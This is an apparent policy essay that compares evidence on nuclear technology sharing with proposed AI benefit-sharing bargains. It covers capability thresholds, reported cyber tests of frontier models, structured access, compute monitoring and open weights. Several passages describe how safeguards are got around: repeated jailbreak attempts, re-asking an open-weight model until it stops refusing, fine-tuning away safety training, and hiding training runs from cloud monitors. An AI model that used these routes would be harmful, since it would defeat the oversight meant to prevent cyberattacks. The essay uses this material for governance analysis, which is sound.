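Kroenig estimated the yearly risk that each of 156 countries would acquire nuclear weapons, allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade. Countries that had received sensitive nuclear help had about eight times the risk of those that had not. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, recipients had more than four times the risk of non-recipients. Recipients might have differed from other countries to begin with, so Kroenig also compared them with only the most similar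 non-recipients. In that comparison, their risk was more than thirteen times as high.

These numbers depend on three countries. Of the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons in the period, only Israel, China and Pakistan had received sensitive help. The result remained statistically significant when Kroenig removed any one of the three from the data, but not when he removed any two.

The histories of individual countries are more persuasive than the statistics. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. China later gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working.

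This help very likely made a difference. But a weapon design has no peaceful use, so these cases are weak evidence against the peaceful sharing that the NPT promises. Sensitive help also did not always lead to a bomb. North Korea tested one in 2006, but the other eight recipients, including Japan, Brazil and Algeria, are not known to have built any. Kroenig cites Egypt as a country that failed because suppliers turned it down, although the study lists French help to Egypt with plutonium separation in 1980.

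Kroenig also tested the effect of ordinary help with building research and power reactors, and the result contradicts Fuhrmann's. Countries that had received such help seemed less likely to acquire weapons, though the difference was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Kroenig suggested that the NPT's bargain might be working, with governments giving up the bomb in exchange for help with research and electricity.

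Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's aid programme, which is the most widely available source of nuclear help and a central part of the bargain. Using data on its projects since 1972, they found that countries receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel, and includes the steps that can produce bomb material. They describe the effect as both large and statistically significant. This is uncomfortable for supporters of the NPT because the aid came from the agency responsible for preventing its misuse.

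### Countries that built power reactors

The political scientist Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He counted a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 states had such a programme and never pursued nuclear weapons. They include Japan, Finland and both Germanys, which all had reasons to worry about their security.

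The figure of 28 is a little high. Seven of these states, such as Ukraine and Slovakia, inherited their reactors when they became independent, and four never finished the reactors they started. The other 17 built reactors and ran them.

Seventeen countries sought nuclear weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity to a grid. Ten of them had a nuclear energy programme at some point while seeking weapons, but it came before the weapons programme in only five: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Some of these cases are doubtful too. Iran had suspended work on its reactor when it began seeking a bomb during its war with Iraq. Only Argentina already had a working power reactor, and scholars still argue about whether it wanted a bomb at all.

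The table gives Miller's simple comparisons, which do not adjust for other differences between countries. The numbers of cases in the first four rows were calculated from the published percentages and sample sizes.

| | With power reactors | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme, counting reactors in operation or under construction | 0.51% (4 starts) | 0.20% (11 starts) |
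| The same, counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% (1 start) | 0.25% (14 starts) |
| American intelligence reports that underestimated a weapons programme | 4 of 27 | 17 of 33 |
| American intelligence reports that overestimated one | 13 of 27 | 5 of 33 |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Years of seeking weapons in which the country faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

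The first row supports the worry that sharing spread weapons, since countries with reactors built or on the way were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme. But countries that can afford reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build even without reactors.

To allow for this, Miller ran nine regressions, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of control variables. In seven, countries with energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant at the 95 percent level. Under the broadest measure, after controls for wealth and industry, having an energy programme implied 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, which would raise a 0.20 percent chance to about 0.28 percent. Having a substantial industrial base raised the odds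 about sevenfold.

Miller left some variables, including sensitive assistance and NPT membership, out of the main analysis because an energy programme might lead to a bomb through either one. For instance, a programme might give a government a reason to import a plutonium plant. Controlling for these variables could hide part of the harm. The analysis found no clear link between energy programmes and weapons, even though leaving the variables out made a link easier to find.

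The data include only 15 starts, though, so the regressions could easily miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges. They are evidence against the idea that power reactors commonly lead to bombs, but they can't rule out that reactors were the deciding factor in one or two countries.

### How reactors can restrain a government

A power reactor gives a country skills and plutonium that could help it build a bomb. Miller argues that it also creates two political obstacles to building one: other governments watch the country more closely, and they can do it more damage by cutting off supplies.

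Reactors attract attention because their owners regularly buy equipment and materials from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies more chances to learn what the owners are doing. The buildings and scientists are easy to identify, and inspectors usually have access to the site. American agencies underestimated weapons programmes much less often in countries with reactors, although Miller could count only declassified assessments.

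The agencies were right in about 37 percent of their assessments of these countries, only slightly more than the 33 percent for countries without reactors. The main difference was that they erred in the other direction, exaggerating the danger almost half the time. This may still have made a secret programme harder to hide, but it could also expose countries with peaceful intentions to unfounded suspicion.

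A government that wants to hide a nuclear weapons programme may do better without power reactors. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. In 1983 the CIA reported that Iraq had no identifiable nuclear weapons programme, and judged that it could have a nuclear weapons capability by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier sold it a sizeable reactor fairly soon. But Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War led to the dismantling of its programme.

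The other restraint is the need for fuel. When Miller was writing, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that relies on imported fuel risks losing much of its electricity if suppliers punish it for seeking a bomb. In 1977 officials in Taiwan met to discuss American demands about its nuclear work. Most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

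Sweden's energy programme had a similar effect, although planners in the late 1940s had intended it to generate electricity with plutonium for weapons as a by-product. The reactors used heavy water from the United States, and diverting them to military work would have violated the spirit of the supply agreement. By 1963 officials had also worked out that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. Sweden would have to buy that fuel from the United States and accept American inspections. The United States kept the price low, partly to encourage countries to make this choice.

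Miller describes Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as easy cases for the argument because all four were friends or allies of the United States. They had other reasons to give way, such as Taiwan's and South Korea's reliance on American military protection.

The restraints also failed several times. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired weapons while running energy programmes, and all but France used those programmes to justify building the plants that made their bomb material. France built its bomb before Washington adopted a tougher policy. South Africa's leaders thought the sanctions against them would continue even if they gave up the bomb, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other foreign policy aims became more important.

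Suppliers created most of these restraints because they feared that reactors would spread bombs. From 1978 the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, adopted the same condition in 1992. Miller's findings are therefore evidence about sharing under increasingly strict supervision, and offer much less reason to think that unsupervised sharing is safe.

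### Yugoslavia's scientists

Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that help with peaceful nuclear technology can even slow a weapons programme. Research on technology transfer in other fields has found that recipients do not always get everything a supplier gives, though most writers on nuclear cooperation assume they do. A country may receive a machine without the practical knowledge needed to use it, and its ability to build a bomb also depends on whether its scientists are willing to spend years on a secret project that other countries condemn.

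Foreign contacts give those scientists other options. A physicist who has trained abroad, published in foreign journals and made friends at a laboratory in Chicago can take a job there, or may feel freer to object to the government's plans if he stays. Hymans takes these options from the economist Albert Hirschman, who described three responses to an unsatisfactory organisation: leaving it ("exit"), complaining ("voice") and staying loyal.

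Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito is a demanding test of the theory that peaceful nuclear aid reliably builds the capacity to make weapons. It received generous aid from the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries when suppliers imposed few controls. But many of its scientists left or resisted the leadership, and Hymans concludes that their foreign ties hastened the programme's collapse.

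One country cannot show how common this is, and Hymans accepts that peaceful cooperation brought some other states closer to a bomb. The theory also has some statistical support. The political scientist Philipp Bleek found no support for either Fuhrmann's or Kroenig's conclusion, and in some of his models countries that received civilian help were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek doubted that the help was the cause and suspected that the models omitted something important. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and was more willing to believe it.

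### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann and Miller classify some of the same countries differently. More than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power but did not start building a power reactor in the years Fuhrmann studied. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also on Miller's list of countries that sought weapons without an energy programme. If a country signed its agreement before its weapons programme began, it strengthens the link Fuhrmann found, but Miller counts it as an example of proliferation without reactors.

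Both choices are reasonable, but they suit different questions. A peaceful nuclear agreement may involve a few scholarships or a small research reactor, and may leave the supplier with little continuing influence. A power programme needs foreign fuel and spare parts for decades. So it is quite possible that training and small projects made weapons programmes slightly more likely, while large projects came with enough supervision and dependence to cancel the effect.

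The number of cases is also very small. Miller found that weapons programmes succeeded about as often in countries with reactors as in countries without them, but this depends on how one classifies North Korea, where an international consortium briefly began building power reactors in the early 2000s. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, the success rate is 50 percent for countries with energy programmes and under 30 percent for those without. Other scholars' lists of weapons programmes produce different results, and in several, countries without reactors succeeded more often. Governments keep weapons programmes secret, so historians often have to guess when one began.

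Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for nuclear help. That would produce a link between nuclear help and weapons even if the help made no difference. In support of this worry, Fuhrmann's dissertation found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and that countries that had legally renounced weapons were less likely to. Suppliers were mostly trying to strengthen allies and help the enemies of their enemies.

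Researchers try to deal with this by checking whether the reactors or the weapons programme came first. Miller used a country's reactors in one year to predict whether it would start a weapons programme in the next. But Sweden had a bomb in mind when it first planned its reactors, years before any researcher would date the start of a weapons programme. Kroenig's comparison of similar countries has the same weakness, because it can match them on income and alliances but not on what their leaders secretly wanted. These hidden intentions would tend to make sharing look more dangerous than it was.

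### Whether the NPT itself made a difference

The effect of the whole bargain is even harder to measure. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a count of 13 statistical studies. In six of them, NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons. The other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

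Even a consistent pattern would not prove that the treaty worked, because countries chose whether to join. Suppose one government never wanted a bomb and signed to get technical help and a good reputation. Another wanted one but signed because its allies insisted, then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. A third signed sincerely, but its next leader wanted a bomb and held back for fear that leaving the treaty would reveal the plan. The treaty restrained the second and third governments but not the first, yet all three appear in the data as members without weapons. Researchers cannot reliably tell them apart by asking, because governments that wanted a bomb have strong reasons to deny it.

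No one can assign countries to the treaty at random, so the closest substitute for an experiment so far is a 2016 analysis by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that were otherwise very similar. Members had an estimated 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for non-members.

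CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer available. Only quite large hidden differences between members and non-members could reverse it. Differences that large are possible, because the most important one is whether a government wants a bomb, and that is what governments hide best.

The estimate also covers the treaty as a whole. Nobody has isolated the effect of its promise of technical help, which is the part an AI bargain would copy. The treaty might have worked just as well with a less generous promise, or it might have attracted fewer members.

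### What carries over to AI

In the nuclear cases, the kind of help and how it was supervised seem to have mattered more than the amount. Sharing weapon designs and plants that make bomb material most clearly helped weapons spread. Power reactors were far larger projects, but foreign suppliers kept control of the fuel and inspectors could visit. The studies conflict over training and small research projects, so their low cost is no reason to assume they are harmless.

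Structured access to AI has some of the same restraints as a power reactor, because the owner can monitor how the AI is used and withdraw access. Critics of conditional access dislike the dependence it creates, but the same kind of dependence gave the United States influence in Taiwan.

Monitoring would probably have similar faults. If AI inspectors behaved like American intelligence agencies, they would miss fewer dangerous projects in the countries they watched but would also raise many false alarms there. A developing state that had accepted monitored computers in good faith would resent the false alarms. A government planning a forbidden training run could do as Iraq did and work somewhere else, using chips bought through smugglers, so inspectors would have to look beyond the computing centres the bargain paid for.

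The slowing effect that Hymans describes would also have a drawback under an AI bargain. If engineers trained under the bargain moved to California, their home government would find it harder to build a dangerous system, but it would also lose the people trained to run the systems its hospitals and schools need.

The comparison is weakest for model weights. A country that receives a reactor needs years and a great deal of money to build another, but a file of weights can be copied to a thousand computers within a day, and every copy works as well as the original. The copies need chips and electricity but no fuel from the original supplier, so that supplier lacks the kind of influence that a nuclear supplier had over Taiwan.

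The need for practical skill also limited the spread of nuclear technology, but it may not limit the spread of AI in the same way. The cylinders in an enrichment plant spin at around 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often crash them, which is why Pakistan needed Chinese technicians as well as Chinese equipment. A trained AI model already contains much of the skill that went into making it, so people who could never have built it can still use it.

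Most of the restraints in the nuclear studies worked on governments, which have power stations to keep running and alliances to protect. A small group that misuses a downloaded model may have neither concern, and could act long before any intelligence agency reports on it.

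## Which AI benefits can be shared without sharing dangerous capabilities

The same AI model weights may help a nurse write a referral letter and help a criminal break into the hospital's network. Nobody can therefore check a model the way a nuclear inspector checks uranium, by measuring the uranium-235 in a sample to see whether its owner has stayed below an agreed level.

### The missing equivalent of weapons-grade uranium

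*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that this is a basic flaw in plans that copy the nuclear bargain. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel that allows some countries to have nuclear material for energy and refuses others. Refusal works only if a country can't get the material elsewhere, and plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce enough to meet that condition.

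The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese chipmakers and better algorithms are weakening the suppliers' leverage. Trained models and technical knowledge are even harder to withhold because people can copy them without limit.

The commentary adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. AI, by contrast, becomes more valuable gradually. Wherever negotiators set a limit, a country just below it would have nearly everything that a country just above it has. This is a problem for a frontier state that wants to keep its lead, but it helps developing states, because a fairly high limit would still leave them most of the medical, farming and office uses.

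Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, agree that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control, but think chips are a good enough basis for rules. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to deliver them. A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Computing power is also easy to measure. Belfield and O'Keefe, who proposed two of the bargains built on chips, are among the paper's co-authors.

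Both papers can be right, because 500 smuggled chips are too few to train a frontier model but enough to run many copies of a finished one. Chip controls can therefore support a limit on training dangerous systems, but they do much less to support a limit on using them.

The objection also overstates how clear the nuclear line is. Making ordinary reactor fuel takes most of the enrichment work that a bomb requires, and the 20 percent line is a convention. Governments could agree on a number for AI too, but it is difficult to find a quantity that stays connected to the danger. Uranium at 90 percent is as dangerous now as it was in 1945, whereas the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls to about a third each year, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After five years at that rate, a training run at their cap of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that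 takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is within the range where Stauffacher's binding rules would begin.

AI Frontiers recommends standards bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization instead of a nuclear-style regime. Such bodies suit a company that wants permission to sell a diagnostic tool, but they have little power over someone who downloads a model to attack a power station and never applies for approval. In June 2025, the commentary said it was uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. The danger from biological weapons is still hard to judge, but tests in 2026 have made the danger from cyberattacks much clearer.

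### Limits based on tested capabilities

Hatz and a co-author suggest defining the limit by what a system can do, for example through an "if-then commitment". The parties agree on a list of dangerous capabilities and a way to test for each. Developers may keep building unless a test finds one of these capabilities. The developer must then do what it promised for that case, such as adding protections or stopping.

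OpenAI already has a threshold of this kind for its own models. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on something close to this. It built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with strong security and no weakness planted for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’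 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so a company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Even so, AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold.

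A limit based on tests like this suits a benefit-sharing bargain because it allows large but harmless models. A university in Ghana could train an enormous model of West African rainfall without breaking the rule, whereas a cap on computation might forbid it. The limit also doesn't weaken when algorithms improve, because a model that can break into Zero Energy fails the test however little computation it took to train.

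But the test comes after training, when the dangerous model already exists and can be stolen. Testers may also fail to find everything a model can do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, says that the institute's setup probably underestimated open-weight models slightly. And capabilities can appear suddenly. A regulator who had seen only Sol's results would have thought Zero Energy was beyond AI for now, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

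Some test results will also be unclear. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level. A treaty would need a rule for such cases, and the safer rule would be to treat the model as dangerous until tests showed otherwise. Inspectors can't test every model, so training computation could still serve as a first filter. They would test the models that took the most computation to train, along with specialised ones in risky fields, and restrict those that failed.

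### Seven benefits, from least to most risky

The table ranks what a frontier state might offer, assuming the systems are about equally capable. A small translation model is harmless even as a free download, while GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off would be dangerous through any kind of access.

| Benefit | What the recipient can do with it | What the supplier can monitor | Whether the supplier can withdraw it | Usefulness to a poor country |
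|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy anything, including AI | Spending, if auditors check | Future payments only | Very high |
| Narrow applications | One task, such as reading X-rays | Use, if the supplier hosts the application | Yes if hosted, no if installed locally | High where the task fits a local need |
| Structured access to a general model | Most writing, analysis and programming tasks | Requests, answers and accounts | Within hours | High where there is internet and trained staff |
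| Monitored cloud compute | Run and train models | Number of chips, hours and patterns of activity | Immediately | High for universities and software firms |
| Chips held by the recipient | Run and train models on its own premises | Little without inspections or built-in controls | Hardly, though they become outdated | Limited by electricity and engineers |
| Training know-how | Build better models with the same chips | Almost nothing | No | Very high for basic skills, low for frontier methods |
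| Open weights | Run, alter and copy a model without permission | Nothing | Never | High, because they are cheap and private |

Riskier benefits are not consistently more or less useful than safer ones. Money is the safest benefit and, for many governments, the most useful. Open weights are also very useful, but they carry the most risk. A supplier can therefore make a good offer without starting with the riskiest benefits in the table.

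### Money and narrow applications

Dennis and colleagues think sharing basic digital infrastructure and applications aimed at development goals is promising and low-risk enough for donors to begin immediately. They cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which 47 percent of people in cities had internet access, compared with 12 percent in rural areas. For most villages, a phone mast would be more useful than the most capable AI model, and it would add very little to anyone's ability to build a dangerous model. A recipient given cash could spend it on advanced chips, but chip-making countries could still refuse to export them.

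Some narrow applications, which each do one job, also help the supplier. Dennis and colleagues mention systems that search public health data for signs of a dangerous new disease, which could warn every country of a pandemic. They compare this with the data on objects in orbit that the United States shares, even with China, to prevent satellites from colliding.

Narrow systems are not always safe, though. Sastry and colleagues note that rules about compute can miss specialised models that need little computation but have dangerous capabilities. A tool that predicts which mutations would help a virus spread might be useful to both vaccine researchers and someone making a weapon. A model's small size is weak evidence that it is safe, so a supplier should distinguish safe tasks, such as counting tuberculosis cases in clinic reports, from dangerous ones, such as redesigning a virus.

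### Structured access

With structured access, the model stays on its owner's servers, so the owner can separate peaceful from dangerous use even when one model is capable of both. The model refuses some requests, other software checks requests and answers for signs of misuse, and the owner can suspend a customer who keeps asking for forbidden help. These controls are probably the closest thing AI has to nuclear safeguards, although they restrict use of the model without changing its capabilities.

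These protections are imperfect. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but because people can keep trying, owners also monitor accounts, where eight suspicious requests from one customer are much easier to notice than one. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk and examines more of their activity together.

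The Zero Energy results show how important it is to keep these protections in place. A criminal group could easily afford the median cost of $168, and it would need no chips, weights or training of its own. If a bargain gave a government an account without safeguards, perhaps to test its own defences, that account would itself be a dangerous capability, which the government or anyone who stole the password might misuse. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. A supplier could reasonably offer such a model widely only with those safeguards on.

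Monitoring has a drawback for the recipient too. The owner can only catch misuse by examining what customers send, and a health or finance ministry may not want a foreign company to do that.

Price also matters. In early 2025, sending a leading model a million tokens (about 750,000 words of English) and getting a million back cost around $18. Dennis and colleagues put this at about 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices have since fallen a long way, so the same subsidy would now buy much more access.

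### How a cloud provider can check shared compute

Sharing cloud compute is riskier than sharing access to models that someone else has trained, because the recipient can use the compute to train its own. The provider can check for a forbidden training run in three ways without reading the customer's data.

The simplest way to check whether a customer has exceeded a compute cap is to count chip-hours. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, reaching a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes at least a billion chip-seconds, or about 278,000 chip-hours. A customer who has rented 50,000 chip-hours cannot have crossed that cap, whatever the chips were doing. Providers already record chips and hours for billing, so this check needs no new technology.

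A customer that uses more than 278,000 chip-hours may be running a popular chatbot rather than training a large model. The provider can check the pattern of activity. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange results. A service for the public is busier by day than by night, and small groups of chips can work separately. The provider can see much of this from electricity use and network traffic.

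Finally, the provider can ask who the customer is and what the project is for, then compare the answers with the activity it observes. It also learns more if it limits how customers use the machines. Dennis and colleagues distinguish infrastructure services, where customers use the hardware directly, from platform services, where they work with tools the provider has already set up. Platform services suit beginners and should be easier to monitor, but a skilled research group would probably find them restrictive.

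A customer could split a training run among several providers or disguise it as ordinary use. To catch this, providers would have to compare records, which raises the risks to privacy and commercial secrets that Sastry and colleagues warn about. In 2024 they listed "privacy-preserving workload monitoring" as a possible policy, and wrote that ideas for governing compute varied greatly in readiness, with some being piloted and others still needing basic research. Counting is the most mature of the three checks. Judging the type of work is feasible when the customer is honest, but much less certain when the customer is trying to hide it.

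None of these checks shows what a finished model can do. They also miss people who use the cloud to run a dangerous model that someone else trained. In July 2026 AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.19 at the developer's advertised price, which is too little for a provider to find by looking for unusually large bills.

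### Chips in the recipient's hands, and the controls built into them

Once a country has the chips, the supplier can no longer monitor their use through bills and network traffic, so it has to rely on inspectors or on controls inside the hardware. The registries, location checks and renewable permissions that Belfield describes could show where a chip is or stop it from working. Sastry and colleagues add two designs that fit a benefit-sharing bargain especially well.

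One option is to restrict how many other chips each chip can connect to. Running a model may take eight chips, while training a frontier model takes many thousands that exchange data at high speed. A hospital could still use chips that communicate quickly with only a few dozen others, but those chips would be nearly useless for a forbidden training run. Developers might find ways to train over slower connections, so the restriction would probably need tightening over time. It also wouldn't stop anyone from running dangerous models small enough to fit on a few chips.

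The other design is multiparty control, in which a large training run can start only if several parties approve it. The supplier, the recipient and an international agency could each hold a digital key, and starting a run would require two of the three. This would prevent the recipient from starting a forbidden run alone and the supplier from blocking a permitted one alone. The limit on the supplier makes the design more attractive to a developing state than an off switch controlled by Washington.

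Scher and colleagues estimate that good on-chip controls will arrive in late 2027 at the earliest. A government that exports chips before then has to rely on records and inspections, and usually cannot add strong controls to the hardware later.

A poor country also needs power, cooling and engineers to use the chips. Their main advantage over cloud compute is independence, because a ministry can keep its records in the country.

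### Training know-how

Know-how comes after chips in the ranking because chips wear out and become outdated, while an engineer who has learned a training method can use it for decades and teach it to others. This is true even though most of what developing states want to learn is harmless.

Recipient countries mostly need people who can choose a model, adapt it to a local language and keep it running. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, so a training programme may also have to pay for jobs at home. The dangerous knowledge is much narrower. It is the methods that let a developer produce a frontier model with fewer chips, since these weaken any limit based on the amount of computation used. Developers rarely publish everything another company would need to repeat their work.

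The line between benefits and dangerous capabilities is blurry for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples. Engineers use it to adapt models, but it can also remove safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training this way, and that standard tests often don't detect the damage. A fine-tuning course for hospital programmers in Lilongwe would therefore also teach some of what a person needs to know to misuse a model. But the basic techniques are already widely known, so withholding the course would hurt the hospital much more than it would hinder misuse.

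### Open weights

For a poor country, open weights have advantages over a subscription. AISI notes that users can run the model privately, adapt it, and pay only for computing. The developer can't change the model or take it away, which removes much of the dependence that worries critics of conditional access.

Releasing a model's weights also removes every protection that depends on the owner's servers. No one can monitor requests, ban a user or repair a safeguard in every copy. Refusals trained into the model remain, but people with the weights can often undo them easily. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Licence terms provide little protection. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese developers used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

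In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, found a similar lag with a different measure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026, but they soon did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model whose weights were released in November matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete AISI's hardest one.

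If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. Promising every recipient open models close to the frontier under a bargain would then mean promising the capability that a limit on AI-enabled cyberattacks is meant to contain. The model might appear even without a bargain, so a limit would have to bind the developers who publish weights, most importantly those in China.

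Özcan and colleagues would allow open release, but in tiers. Developers would release more of a model only when there is good evidence that its risks are manageable. There is no common standard at present, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In a bargain, the tiers could also work as a schedule. A supplier would first offer a new model through structured access, while testers looked for dangerous capabilities and defenders used the model to find and repair security flaws. If the tests were reassuring, the supplier would publish the weights months later. The delay would do little harm to most hospitals and schools. Publishing the weights would still be irreversible, so it should require stronger evidence than opening an API.

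### A health ministry's needs

A health ministry with 600 clinics that each see 50 patients a day might want help reading X-rays for tuberculosis, advice for nurses in two local languages, forecasts of medicine stocks and early warning of outbreaks. If each consultation used 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens with a general model, the clinics would use 30 million of each per day. At the early 2025 price of $18 for a million of each, that would cost $540 a day, or $162,000 for a year of 300 working days. It should cost much less now.

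| Benefit | What the ministry would get | The limit it could put under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Electricity, X-ray machines and phones for nurses | None, unless the money buys large numbers of chips |
| Narrow applications | X-ray reading, stock forecasts and outbreak alerts | A limit on help with biological weapons, if a tool also predicts how to make a pathogen worse |
| Structured access | Advice and translation for nurses | Limits on help with cyber or biological attacks, if someone gets past the safeguards |
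| Monitored cloud compute | A model adapted to local languages and diseases | A cap on training, if someone hides a larger run in the ministry's account |
| Chips | The same model, with patient records kept at home | A cap on training, if the state secretly combines many such machines |
| Training know-how | Staff who can adapt and repair the system | A cap on training, because better methods achieve more below it |
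| Open weights | A private model that no supplier can switch off | Any limit on dangerous capabilities, permanently if the tests missed something |

The ministry could meet all four needs without coming near a limit meant to prevent catastrophe. One server with eight chips could probably handle the consultations using a medium-sized open model that had passed its tests. Running at its full theoretical speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip, the server would take almost four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It is also only half the size of the smallest group of chips that Scher and colleagues would require a country to register.

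The ministry's fifth need, protecting its clinics from hackers, is harder to meet safely. The best tool for finding weaknesses in hospital software may soon be a model like GPT-6.2 Astra with at least some of its safeguards off, and someone could use the same tool to attack hospitals elsewhere. The supplier could run the model itself and send the ministry a list of repairs. This would share the benefit without the capability, but the ministry would have to let a foreign company or government see the weaknesses in its network.

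## Whether both sides can be held to the bargain

In a benefit-sharing bargain, a benefit that the supplier can withdraw gives the recipient a reason to keep obeying the limit, but also a reason to worry that the supplier will change its mind. The supplier can close a cloud account, for example, within hours. It cannot take back a power line or an engineer's training, so the recipient of those benefits is safe, but it also no longer loses anything by breaking the limit.

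Suppose a frontier state promises a government computing services worth $50 million a year for ten years. A foreign developer then offers the government $120 million to host a forbidden project, which inspectors have an even chance of finding. If the frontier state had delivered the whole $500 million at the start, as chips, the government would keep them either way and might well take the developer's money. With yearly delivery, a government caught at the start would lose $500 million, so its expected loss is $250 million and it should refuse. But the expected loss shrinks each year. At the start of the seventh year, only $200 million is still to come, so the expected loss is $100 million and hosting the project would be profitable.

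An unreliable supplier weakens the limit too. Suppose that each year from the second on, the supplier has a 10 percent chance of ending the service for reasons of its own. The ten-year promise is then worth about $326 million to the government. The government has less to lose by cheating, so hosting the project pays from the fifth year instead of the seventh. A frontier state that wants to enforce a limit by threatening to withdraw access has to convince recipients that it won't withdraw it for any other reason.

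### Payments for nuclear cooperation

The IAEA's members set a yearly target for its technical cooperation fund. According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), they paid between 92 and 99 percent of the target every year from 2015 to 2024. In 2024 they paid €91.2 million of €96 million, and the United States paid nearly all of its €24 million share. Of the 177 members, 111 paid in full, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. Spain, whose share was almost €2 million, pledged less than a quarter of that and paid none of it during the year.

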